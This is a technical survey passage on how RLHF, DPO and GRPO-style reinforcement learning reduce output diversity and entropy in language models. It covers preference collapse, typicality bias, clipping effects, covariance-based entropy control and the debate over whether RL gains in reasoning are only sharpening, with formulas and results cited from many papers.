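$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

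Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, note that $\beta$ typically lies between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the odds that raters prefer one answer over another to the power $1/\beta$, which is between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer the first of two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ favours it by about a million to one. A 51% majority produces odds of about 1.5 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$ and 55 to 1 at $\beta=0.01$.

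Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the policy almost never gives the answers that a minority of raters prefer. They stress that this can happen even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. They instead define preference matching, in which the probability of answer $y$ is $e^{r(y)}/\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}$, so an 80–20 split among raters produces an 80–20 split in the answers.

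They prove that the objective has this solution only if it replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the global optimum. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the bias.

Applying the entropy bonus directly worked badly on OPT-1.3B, one of their two models. The model's perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suggest that most possible token strings are nonsense and that the reward model had not learned to give them low rewards, so a policy matching its preferences would produce some of them. They therefore restricted preference matching to meaningful text, which reduced the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's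 preferences from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B.

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but weaken its link to entropy. The KL penalty combines two terms, since $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})-H(\pi)$. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ keeps the policy's answers plausible to the reference model, and the entropy $H(\pi)$ keeps them varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two terms separate weights:

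$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\eta\,H(\pi)-\beta\,H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\eta}\,e^{r(y)/\eta}$, which is the standard optimum raised to the power $\beta/\eta$. Raising $\eta$ above $\beta$ therefore acts like applying a temperature of $\eta/\beta$ to whole answers. In the 80–20 example with $\beta=0.1$, raising $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the odds from a million to one to about 1,000 to one, and raising it to 1 restores the raters' odds of 4 to 1.

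The researchers compared this method with DPO using versions of Mistral 7B. On chat prompts, this method gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature changes for all nine pairs of quality and diversity measures. When they also tested DPO with sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens, this method was still better for six of the nine pairs.

In mathematics, standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but Soft Preference Learning beat it by 10% on the hardest school-level problems when the models had 128 attempts. Soft Preference Learning also reduced overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, where DPO had worsened calibration.

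The best results came from intermediate values of $\eta$, well short of proportional representation. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data is one reason. Raters disagreed in 37% of comparisons in their chat dataset, and much of this may have been random error. When disagreement is random error, amplifying the majority cancels individual mistakes, as a vote does. But the same amplification removes real opinions when people disagree about a question such as how to reduce income inequality.

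### When raters favour familiar text

Equally good answers can also receive unequal rewards because one sounds more familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after the prompting method it proposes as a remedy, call this typicality bias. They base the idea on psychological research showing that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. As a rough measure of how typical an answer is, they use its log-probability under a base model, so that the reward becomes

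$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's actual quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

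Among answers of equal quality, this is exact sharpening. Two such answers with reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 start at a ratio of 2 to 1. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 4 to 1. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.01 raises the exponent to 11 and the ratio to about 2,000 to 1. A more accurate reward model would not prevent this, because it would also learn the raters' bias more accurately. The derivation, like the formula it builds on, assumes perfect optimisation.

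To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and computed each answer's average log-probability per token under a large base model. They fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of having the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below its average to one above.

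Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearer answer could be both more probable under the base model and more helpful, which would look like a bias towards typical text. In a second test, on four other preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 54–62% of pairs. This test did not control for correctness, and in one of the datasets the judgements came from GPT-4 rather than people.

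The exponent is much less certain than the existence of a bias, because the regression used log-probability per token while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of equal length $T$, the fitted bias corresponds to an exponent of $1+\alpha/(\beta T)$. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 1.03 for 200-token answers and 1.57 for ten-token answers, whereas inserting 0.57 directly into the original formula would give 6.7. Typicality bias may therefore sharpen short replies, such as one-line jokes, more than long ones, if raters judge both the same way.

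*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that outputs can be more varied than the target data, depending on the model and dataset, so collapse is not certain.

### What DPO does to rejected answers

Slocum and colleagues' analysis of majorities covers DPO as well as RLHF, because the two share the same optimum in theory. But this assumes that the data show the true proportion of raters who prefer each answer. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

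$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If the dataset contains only one judgement on a pair, the observed preference is 100%, whatever the wider population thinks. The loss for that pair then keeps falling as the ratio of $\pi(y_w)$ to $\pi(y_l)$ grows, without reaching a minimum at any finite ratio. Perfect optimisation would push the rejected answer's probability towards zero for every positive $\beta$, even if it was nearly as good as the preferred answer. In practice, training stops earlier, and conflicting judgements on similar pairs may also limit the ratio.

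The loss also depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so the loss can fall even when both answers become less likely. Suppose the example model, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, trains on a pair in which the second answer is preferred to the third. If the second falls to 0.2 and the third to 0.01, the loss at $\beta=0.1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.60. The first answer, which was not part of the comparison, rises to 0.79.

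A neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, so an update that makes a rejected answer less likely can also reduce the probability of a preferred answer with similar wording. This would not happen if the model had a separate score for each answer, because each update would then raise the preferred answer's score.

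## How reinforcement learning updates lower entropy

When all correct answers earn the same reward, the ideal policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference model. Real training often doesn't preserve these proportions, and during RLVR average token entropy frequently drops close to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. To see why, we need to look at how a single update changes the model's next-token probabilities.

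### One update

GRPO samples a group of answers to a prompt, often eight, and scores each one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

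Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the result. The update then changes the token scores $z_v$, also called logits. If training could adjust each logit separately, sampling token $a$ with advantage $A$ would change them by

$$\Delta z_v=\eta A\,\big(\mathbf 1[v=a]-p(v)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\mathbf 1[v=a]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. A positive advantage raises the sampled token's logit and lowers the rest, and a negative advantage does the reverse. Averaging over all the tokens that the model could have sampled gives

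$$\mathbb E[\Delta z_v]=\eta\,p(v)\,\big(A(v)-\bar A\big)$$

where $A(v)$ is the average advantage of answers that continue with token $v$, and $\bar A$ is the average over all tokens.

### Why entropy usually falls

A small change in the logits changes each probability by $\Delta p(v)\approx p(v)\,(\Delta z_v-\overline{\Delta z})$, where $\overline{\Delta z}$ is the average logit change weighted by probability. Because the probability changes sum to zero, the change in entropy is approximately $-\sum_v\Delta p(v)\log p(v)$. Combining the two gives

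$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_v p(v)\,\big(\Delta z_v-\overline{\Delta z}\big)\log p(v)=-\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim p}\big(\log p(v),\,\Delta z_v\big)$$

Entropy therefore falls when the logits of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely ones. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of entropy collapse on this formula.

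A distribution over two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325 nats (one nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). If only the likely token's logit changes, rising by 0.2, the covariance between log-probability and logit change is $0.9\times0.1\times(\ln0.9-\ln0.1)\times0.2\approx0.040$.

| Change | New probabilities | Estimated entropy change, nats | Exact change, nats |
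|---|---|---|---|
| Likely token's logit +0.2 | 0.917, 0.083 | −0.040 | −0.038 |
| Rare token's logit +0.2 | 0.881, 0.119 | +0.040 | +0.041 |

Rewards determine which of these happens. Suppose the likely token leads to a correct answer with reward 1 and the rare token to a wrong one with reward 0. The average reward is 0.9, so the advantages (without dividing by the standard deviation) are 0.1 and −0.9. The average update raises the likely token's logit by $0.09\eta$ and lowers the rare token's by the same amount. If the rare token is the correct one, both changes reverse and entropy rises. So entropy tends to fall when the model's confident choices are usually right.

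Cui and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole answer as a single choice. The covariance stayed positive throughout training, and its curve closely resembled that of the drop in entropy at each step. The covariance was larger on easy problems, where the model's high-probability answers are more reliably correct.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, divide token updates into four cases:

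| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

In this approximation, a token counts as likely if its probability is above $e^{-H}$, which is 0.72 in the two-token example. Entropy collapses when updates that lower it consistently outweigh updates that raise it.

Hao and colleagues also found a weakness in how Cui and colleagues apply the covariance to individual tokens. The formula compares alternative tokens in one context, but the practical version compares each token with the average of a whole batch, which mixes many contexts. Across three models, the practical version's rank correlation with the measured entropy change was only 0.04 to 0.08. Hao and colleagues obtained 0.61 to 0.72 with an estimate that accounts for the entropy at each position.

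### Entropy and accuracy during training

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, on mathematics and code. They used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94% and 93%.

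In each run, a simple curve linked validation accuracy $R$ to entropy $H$:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, three reinforcement learning algorithms all followed the same curve. Accuracy reaches its ceiling, $b-a$, when entropy is zero. The researchers describe this as the policy trading entropy for reward until no entropy remains.

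When fitted to the first 36 steps of training for the Qwen2.5 models, the curve also predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. For the final step, the errors were 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in code.

Cui and colleagues doubt that the law is universal, because studies with other starting models or off-policy data found different entropy patterns. The law's good forecasts also do not show that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could link them even if something else causes both changes.

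### Restraining a few tokens

The usual ways of keeping entropy up worked poorly in these experiments. An entropy bonus had little effect at weights of 0.0001 and 0.001, and made entropy explode at 0.01. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not outperform the other runs. A KL penalty towards the starting model also stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy.

Cui and colleagues instead targeted the few tokens with extreme covariance. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. They proposed two methods:

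- Clip-Cov picks a random set of high-covariance tokens, equal to 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update.
- KL-Cov keeps every token but adds a KL penalty for those with the highest covariance (the top 0.2% for the 7B model and 0.02% for the 32B model). The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the answers.

The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

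| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, % | Qwen2.5-32B, % |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The 32B model gained the most on AIME, a difficult American high-school competition. KL-Cov raised its accuracy from 21.8% to 36.8% on the 2024 problems and from 16.2% to 30.8% on the 2025 problems. When entropy under ordinary GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times as high.

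*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, based on training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and testing it on five mathematics benchmarks. Both methods raised entropy from 0.018 to about 0.2. Pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, rose from 71.3% to 75.8% with Clip-Cov and 74.4% with KL-Cov. However, average accuracy on a single attempt stayed at 45.0% with Clip-Cov and fell to 43.5% with KL-Cov.

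### How clipping favours likely tokens

GRPO often makes several updates with the same batch of answers to save computation. It limits each token's influence based on the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated the answer. Under the common limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a token in a correct answer stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a wrong answer stops contributing once its ratio falls below 0.8.

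These limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently, even though they look symmetric. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. A token at 0.9 can't reach it, because its probability would have to be 1.08. The upper limit therefore mostly stops rare tokens in correct answers from rising, which lowers entropy relative to training without the limit. The lower limit mostly keeps rare tokens in wrong answers from falling further, which raises entropy. A likely token can reach the lower limit too, but falling from 0.9 to 0.72 takes a logit change of 1.25, while falling from 0.01 to 0.008 takes 0.22.

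Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of clipping by giving answers random rewards in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. Random rewards favour no token on average, so to a first approximation any systematic change in entropy comes from clipping. With clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect, and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models.

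The proof assumes that one token dominates each next-token distribution, which is often true of language models. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on school mathematics, the share of positions where a single token had a probability of at least 0.9 rose from 78% before training to 92% after 360 steps. When training started from random weights, which give nearly uniform probabilities, entropy stayed roughly constant.

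The proof also assumes each logit can be adjusted independently, so Park and colleagues tested the result on a real network with its usual optimiser. They copied a partly trained model and changed only the clipping in the next update. Turning on the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0016 nats, and turning on the lower limit raised it by about 0.0005 nats.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with correct rewards, three times for each setting. Removing the upper limit raised average pass@32 from 53.5% to 58.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, while accuracy on a single attempt barely changed (38.0% and 38.2%). Removing the lower limit reduced both.

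A milder option, clip-higher, raises only the upper limit, typically from 1.2 to 1.28. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, this increased final entropy from 0.018 to 0.539. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, clip-higher averaged 38.8% for the 7B model and 47.2% for the 32B model, below both covariance methods.

Clipping cannot be the only cause of collapse. With one update per batch, the probability ratio is always 1, so the clipping limits never apply. The entropy of Jin and colleagues' model still fell from about 0.37 to 0.12 in this case. It ended at 0.023 with two updates per batch and 0.018 with four.

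### Positive advantages and overconfidence

Jin and colleagues attribute most of the entropy collapse to tokens with positive advantages. The model mostly samples tokens that are already likely. A positive advantage makes these tokens even more likely, while a negative advantage moves probability from them to the alternatives. To test this, the researchers trained some models without the negative advantages and others without the positive ones.

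| Training | Entropy, nats | Average accuracy, % | pass@64, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| No negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

Hao and colleagues found the same contrast in entropy in their own experiments.

In the two-token example, the model samples the likely token nine times as often as the rare one, but each sample moves the logits only a ninth as far. If both tokens led to equally good answers, these effects would cancel on average, so frequent sampling alone does not explain the fall in entropy. The effects stop cancelling when the likely token leads to correct answers more often, or when a batch happens not to include the rare token.

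Entropy also depends on the training prompts. Jin and colleagues' models generally ended with lower entropy when trained on fewer or more similar problems. Accuracy fell surprisingly little, and a model trained on 616 problems performed about as well as one trained on roughly 17,000.

Collapse also coincided with overconfidence. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap, so the model's confidence became a weaker sign of correctness. Rewarding low entropy worsened this effect, while rewarding high entropy reduced it. These comparisons used average log-probabilities per token, which are only indirect evidence about calibration in the usual sense.

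### Correct answers that a batch misses

A batch of eight answers can easily miss a correct method that the model seldom uses. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, show how this can reduce the method's probability even though every correct answer earns the same reward. With unlimited samples and a KL penalty, the optimum never lowers the probability of a correct answer. With $G$ samples, of which $N_i$ are answer $i$, the policy that best fits the batch is instead

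$$\hat\pi(y_i)=\frac{1}{Z'}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{N_iA_i}{\beta G}\right)$$

For an answer missing from the batch, the exponential is 1, so the update only divides its probability by $Z'$. If $Z'$ is above 1, every missing answer loses probability, right or wrong. $Z'$ is above 1 whenever the correct answers in the batch were all more probable than the wrong ones.

Suppose a model uses correct method A with probability 0.6 and correct method B with probability 0.1, and makes an error with probability 0.3. In a batch of eight samples, there is a 43% chance that none uses B. If five samples use A and three are errors, and $\beta=1$, then $Z'$ is 1.26. The best fit raises the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.77 and lowers that of B from 0.10 to 0.08. One gradient step moves the model only part of the way to this fit, but it still makes B less likely to appear in the next batch.

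The researchers demonstrated this with a tiny classifier that earned the full reward for labeling a Persian cat either "Cat" or "Persian". It always settled on one label, and which one depended on early luck in sampling. Larger groups delayed this but did not prevent it. Similar luck could explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' models usually settled on one of two equally rewarded numbers.

The loss can also spread to related prompts through the network's shared weights. When the classifier trained only on Persians, it also became worse at recognising Siamese cats, and the damage was greater when the two breeds had more similar features.

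Fan and colleagues counter the bias by multiplying the advantage of each correct answer by the number of wrong answers in its group, which gives more weight to hard problems. For Qwen3-14B, this raised average pass@8 on six mathematics benchmarks to 78.8%, compared with 77.0% for the best alternative. They used the best checkpoint from each run, which may overstate the scores of all the methods.

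Falling entropy can reinforce itself. According to the analysis in *STARE* (2026), a more concentrated policy samples fewer rare tokens, so later batches contain fewer of the updates that would raise entropy. Concentration can also remove the learning signal. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time and GRPO samples answers in groups of eight, all eight are correct in 66% of groups, and those groups provide no signal. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that entropy collapsed more severely under GRPO after longer SFT.

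### Where in an answer the change falls

Reinforcement learning changes a model unevenly, which average entropy does not show. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after training, at each position in the trained model's answers to AIME problems. They studied DAPO, which uses clip-higher and no KL penalty, and SimpleRL, a more conservative training recipe. The distributions were almost identical at over 83% of positions for DAPO and over 98% for SimpleRL. They removed the least likely tokens before comparing, so the results would not show small changes among those tokens.

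The average change was largest near the start of an answer, where the model chooses an approach. It was smaller in the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its result and stops. Most of the unchanged positions already had low entropy, so much of the fall in average entropy probably comes from a minority of positions where several next tokens were plausible.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with an upper clipping limit of 1.2, the largest changes were mostly at positions where the base model had been uncertain, and the trained model's entropy there was low. With a limit of 1.28, its entropy there was higher.

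These few positions account for most of the gain in accuracy. Meng and colleagues let the base model write the answers but took the next token from the SimpleRL model wherever the two models differed strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of tokens raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 8% to over 25%, the level of the trained model. Conversely, putting base-model tokens into about 5% of positions brought the trained model back to 8%. For DAPO, the shares of tokens replaced in the two experiments were 8% and 10%.

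The entropy of the first token is useful to track because early choices shape the rest of an answer. It depends only on the prompt, so different continuations cannot affect it. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, measured it while training Pythia 2.8B on chat prompts with GRPO and a reward model. First-token entropy fell steadily. Over the same period, answers became less diverse in both meaning and style, as measured by embedding distance between whole answers.

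Tomihari suggests that this loss of diversity arises partly because the model's internal representations of different texts are similar. Before choosing a token, the model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, or vector. These vectors tend to point in similar directions even for unrelated texts (their average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia), so reinforcing a token in one context can make it more likely in many others. The experiment tracked only one small model and does not show how much of the lost diversity came from the first token.

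### When entropy does not fall

Accuracy can improve without a lasting loss of entropy. Jin and colleagues used an entropy bonus that strengthened when entropy fell below its starting level and weakened when entropy rose above it. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems kept rising and ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for ordinary GRPO. Across the five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 45.4%, against 45.0% for GRPO, and pass@64 was 73.8%, against 71.3%. Cui and colleagues' curve may therefore apply only to training without entropy control.

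Random rewards can even raise entropy. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave answers random rewards between 0 and 1 and varied the prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy stayed low when the model trained on 100 mathematics problems, but when it trained on 10,000 varied chat prompts, its entropy jumped at the first step and stayed high.

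Olmo 3 showed a similar contrast. With 10,000 mixed prompts, entropy eventually rose in all three versions, first in the base model, then in the SFT version and last in the DPO version. In the SFT version, it rose at around step 400, when scores for mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions all collapsed. With 100 mathematics problems, entropy fell slightly. Accuracy on school mathematics dropped from 86% to about 32%, but scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points.

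Clay and colleagues argue that random rewards on broad prompts flatten the distribution by encouraging every possible response. But rewards unrelated to the answers have no covariance with token probabilities, so the formula predicts no average change in entropy before clipping. Random errors building up in the network's shared weights seem a more likely cause, though the experiment did not test this. The narrow prompt set was also a hundred times smaller, so the model saw each problem far more often, and it is hard to separate the effect of repetition from that of subject matter.

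Rising entropy can accompany failure under meaningful rewards too. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes entropy surging repeatedly in models trained to act as agents over several steps. When most of an agent's actions are already valid, penalising a bad sequence can also make similar good sequences less likely. The distribution then flattens, and degenerate patterns appear more often.

*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) found that entropy rose sharply as reward began to collapse in two models, each trained on two datasets. Suppressing the tokens with the largest predicted increases in entropy made training more stable, while suppressing those with the largest predicted decreases made the collapse come sooner.

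## Whether reasoning gains from reinforcement learning are only sharpening

Reinforcement learning makes language models better at solving mathematics and programming problems on a single attempt, but researchers disagree about how. Some think the base model can already produce the correct solutions and training only makes them more likely. Others think training also teaches the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

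A base model gives every possible text some probability, so it could in principle produce any solution. In practice, researchers count a problem as beyond the base model if a few hundred attempts all fail. By this standard, training that raised a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in ten would count as teaching something new, even though it only made an existing option more likely.

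### Base models catch up with more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provided the best-known evidence for the sharpening view. It compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, with k as high as 1,024. The mathematics tests mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. The trained versions did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

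Tests on code and on mathematics with images gave similar results, although the starting models had already had some post-training. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lower entropy explains only part of this loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

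Distillation, which is fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning mostly selects among those the base model already has.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found a similar crossover in formal proof in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, using the proof checker Lean, which accepts only complete, valid proofs. They trained a DeepSeek prover with GRPO on 9,600 theorems and tested it on 200 others. Training clearly helped with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but with 512 attempts the trained model did worse than the starting model.

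To find out why, they ranked the correct proofs of each training theorem by their probability under the starting model. Training usually made the most probable correct proofs more likely, but almost never the rarest ones. The model had sampled these rare proofs during training, so Fan and colleagues' explanation, that batches miss rare answers, cannot fully account for this result. He and colleagues suspect a bias in the optimiser.

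Rare solutions affect pass@k most when k is large. Suppose training raises the probability of every correct proof by a fifth. For a theorem that the model proves half the time, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but pass@512 stays near 100%. For a theorem that it proves once in 512 attempts, pass@1 hardly changes, while pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

He and colleagues therefore reduced the reward for a correct proof by up to 25% if it was among the more probable answers in its group. A larger training run with this change, two updates per batch and a stronger KL penalty produced a model that proved 88.8% of the held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the starting model. However, DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained version reached 87.5% without the modified reward, so ordinary GRPO does not always reduce coverage at 128 attempts. DeepSeek's training theorems are unpublished, though,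 and may have overlapped with the test.

### Sharpening without a reward for correctness

If reinforcement learning only sharpens, similar gains should be possible without feedback on which answers are correct. Huang and colleagues explain why this might work. It is easy to compute the probability of a finished answer, but finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. A model may therefore give its highest probability to a good answer that sampling seldom produces.

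The simplest test was to draw 50 answers and keep the one with the highest probability. This raised accuracy in 24 of 42 combinations of model and task and lowered it in the other 18, compared with always taking the most likely next token. The relative changes ranged from −15% to +127%, so a high probability is an unreliable sign of correctness.

A developer can make such gains permanent by fine-tuning the model on the answers it kept, or by using the log-probability of each answer as the reward in reinforcement learning. Sharpening can stop once the most probable answer has more than half of the total probability, because taking the most likely token at each step will then always produce that answer.

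Karan and Du sharpen without any training. Their method, power sampling, draws whole answers in proportion to a power of their probability under the base model. As in the earlier example with "Yes" and "Well", this can favour a different opening from a low temperature. Suppose an answer can begin with token a, with probability 0.6, or token b, with probability 0.4. Token a leads to ten equally likely endings and token b to only one, so each answer beginning with a has a probability of just 0.06. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers favours b, while squaring token probabilities favours a:

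$$P_{\text{whole}}(b)=\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2+10\times0.06^2}=0.82,\qquad P_{\text{token}}(a)=\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2+0.4^2}=0.69$$

Power sampling helps when the model is likely to take a first step that leads to many different mistakes. It can hurt when a correct idea has many possible wordings, because each wording then has a low probability.

An older statistical technique, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, avoids the sum over all possible answers. The program writes a block of tokens, picks a random earlier position and rewrites everything after it. It replaces the old version $y$ with the new version $y'$ with probability

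$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(y')^{\alpha}\,q(y\mid y')}{p(y)^{\alpha}\,q(y'\mid y)}\right\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the power and $q(y'\mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ when the current version is $y$. The sum cancels out of the ratio. Karan and Du used a power of 4 and ten rewrites per block, which took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500, a set of competition problems. *Power-SMC* (2026) later reached comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

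The table gives single-attempt accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO trained only on mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500, % | HumanEval (code), % | GPQA (science), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling also solved more MATH500 problems than GRPO over repeated attempts, and it matched the base model when many attempts were allowed. But lowering the temperature alone provided 19.4 of the 28.9 points that GRPO gained on MATH500, so much of the apparent benefit of training comes from removing random sampling errors on this test.

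### Sharpening and task reward on harder problems

Mittal and colleagues compared the two explanations within one reinforcement learning framework. Some runs rewarded correct answers, while others rewarded answers for being probable under the starting model, which is pure sharpening. All three starting models were already instruction-tuned, so these experiments do not compare base models with trained ones. The table shows single-attempt accuracy in percent, with power sampling at a power of 4. HMMT is a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT.

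| Model and test | Start | Power sampling | Sharpening, best checkpoint | Sharpening, end of training | Task reward, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH500 | 38.2 | 46.3 | 40.9 | 1.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MATH500 | 58.3 | 65.8 | 63.5 | 19.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 35.4 | 12.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 28.5 | 19.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 16.6 |

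Training for sharpening helped at first and then collapsed, because the most probable answers tend to be very short. Every additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. An answer of ten tokens with probability 0.5 each has a log-probability of −6.9, while a careful solution of 1,000 tokens with probability 0.95 each has −51.3. The sharpening reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the problem was the objective rather than the optimiser.

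As a check, Mittal and colleagues computed the reward over a fixed number of tokens, so that stopping early brought no advantage. This removed most of the collapse, and final accuracy on MATH500 was 44.5% for Llama and 60.0% for Qwen. Task reward under the same fixed-length rule still did better, with 50.6% for Llama and 65.8% for Qwen.

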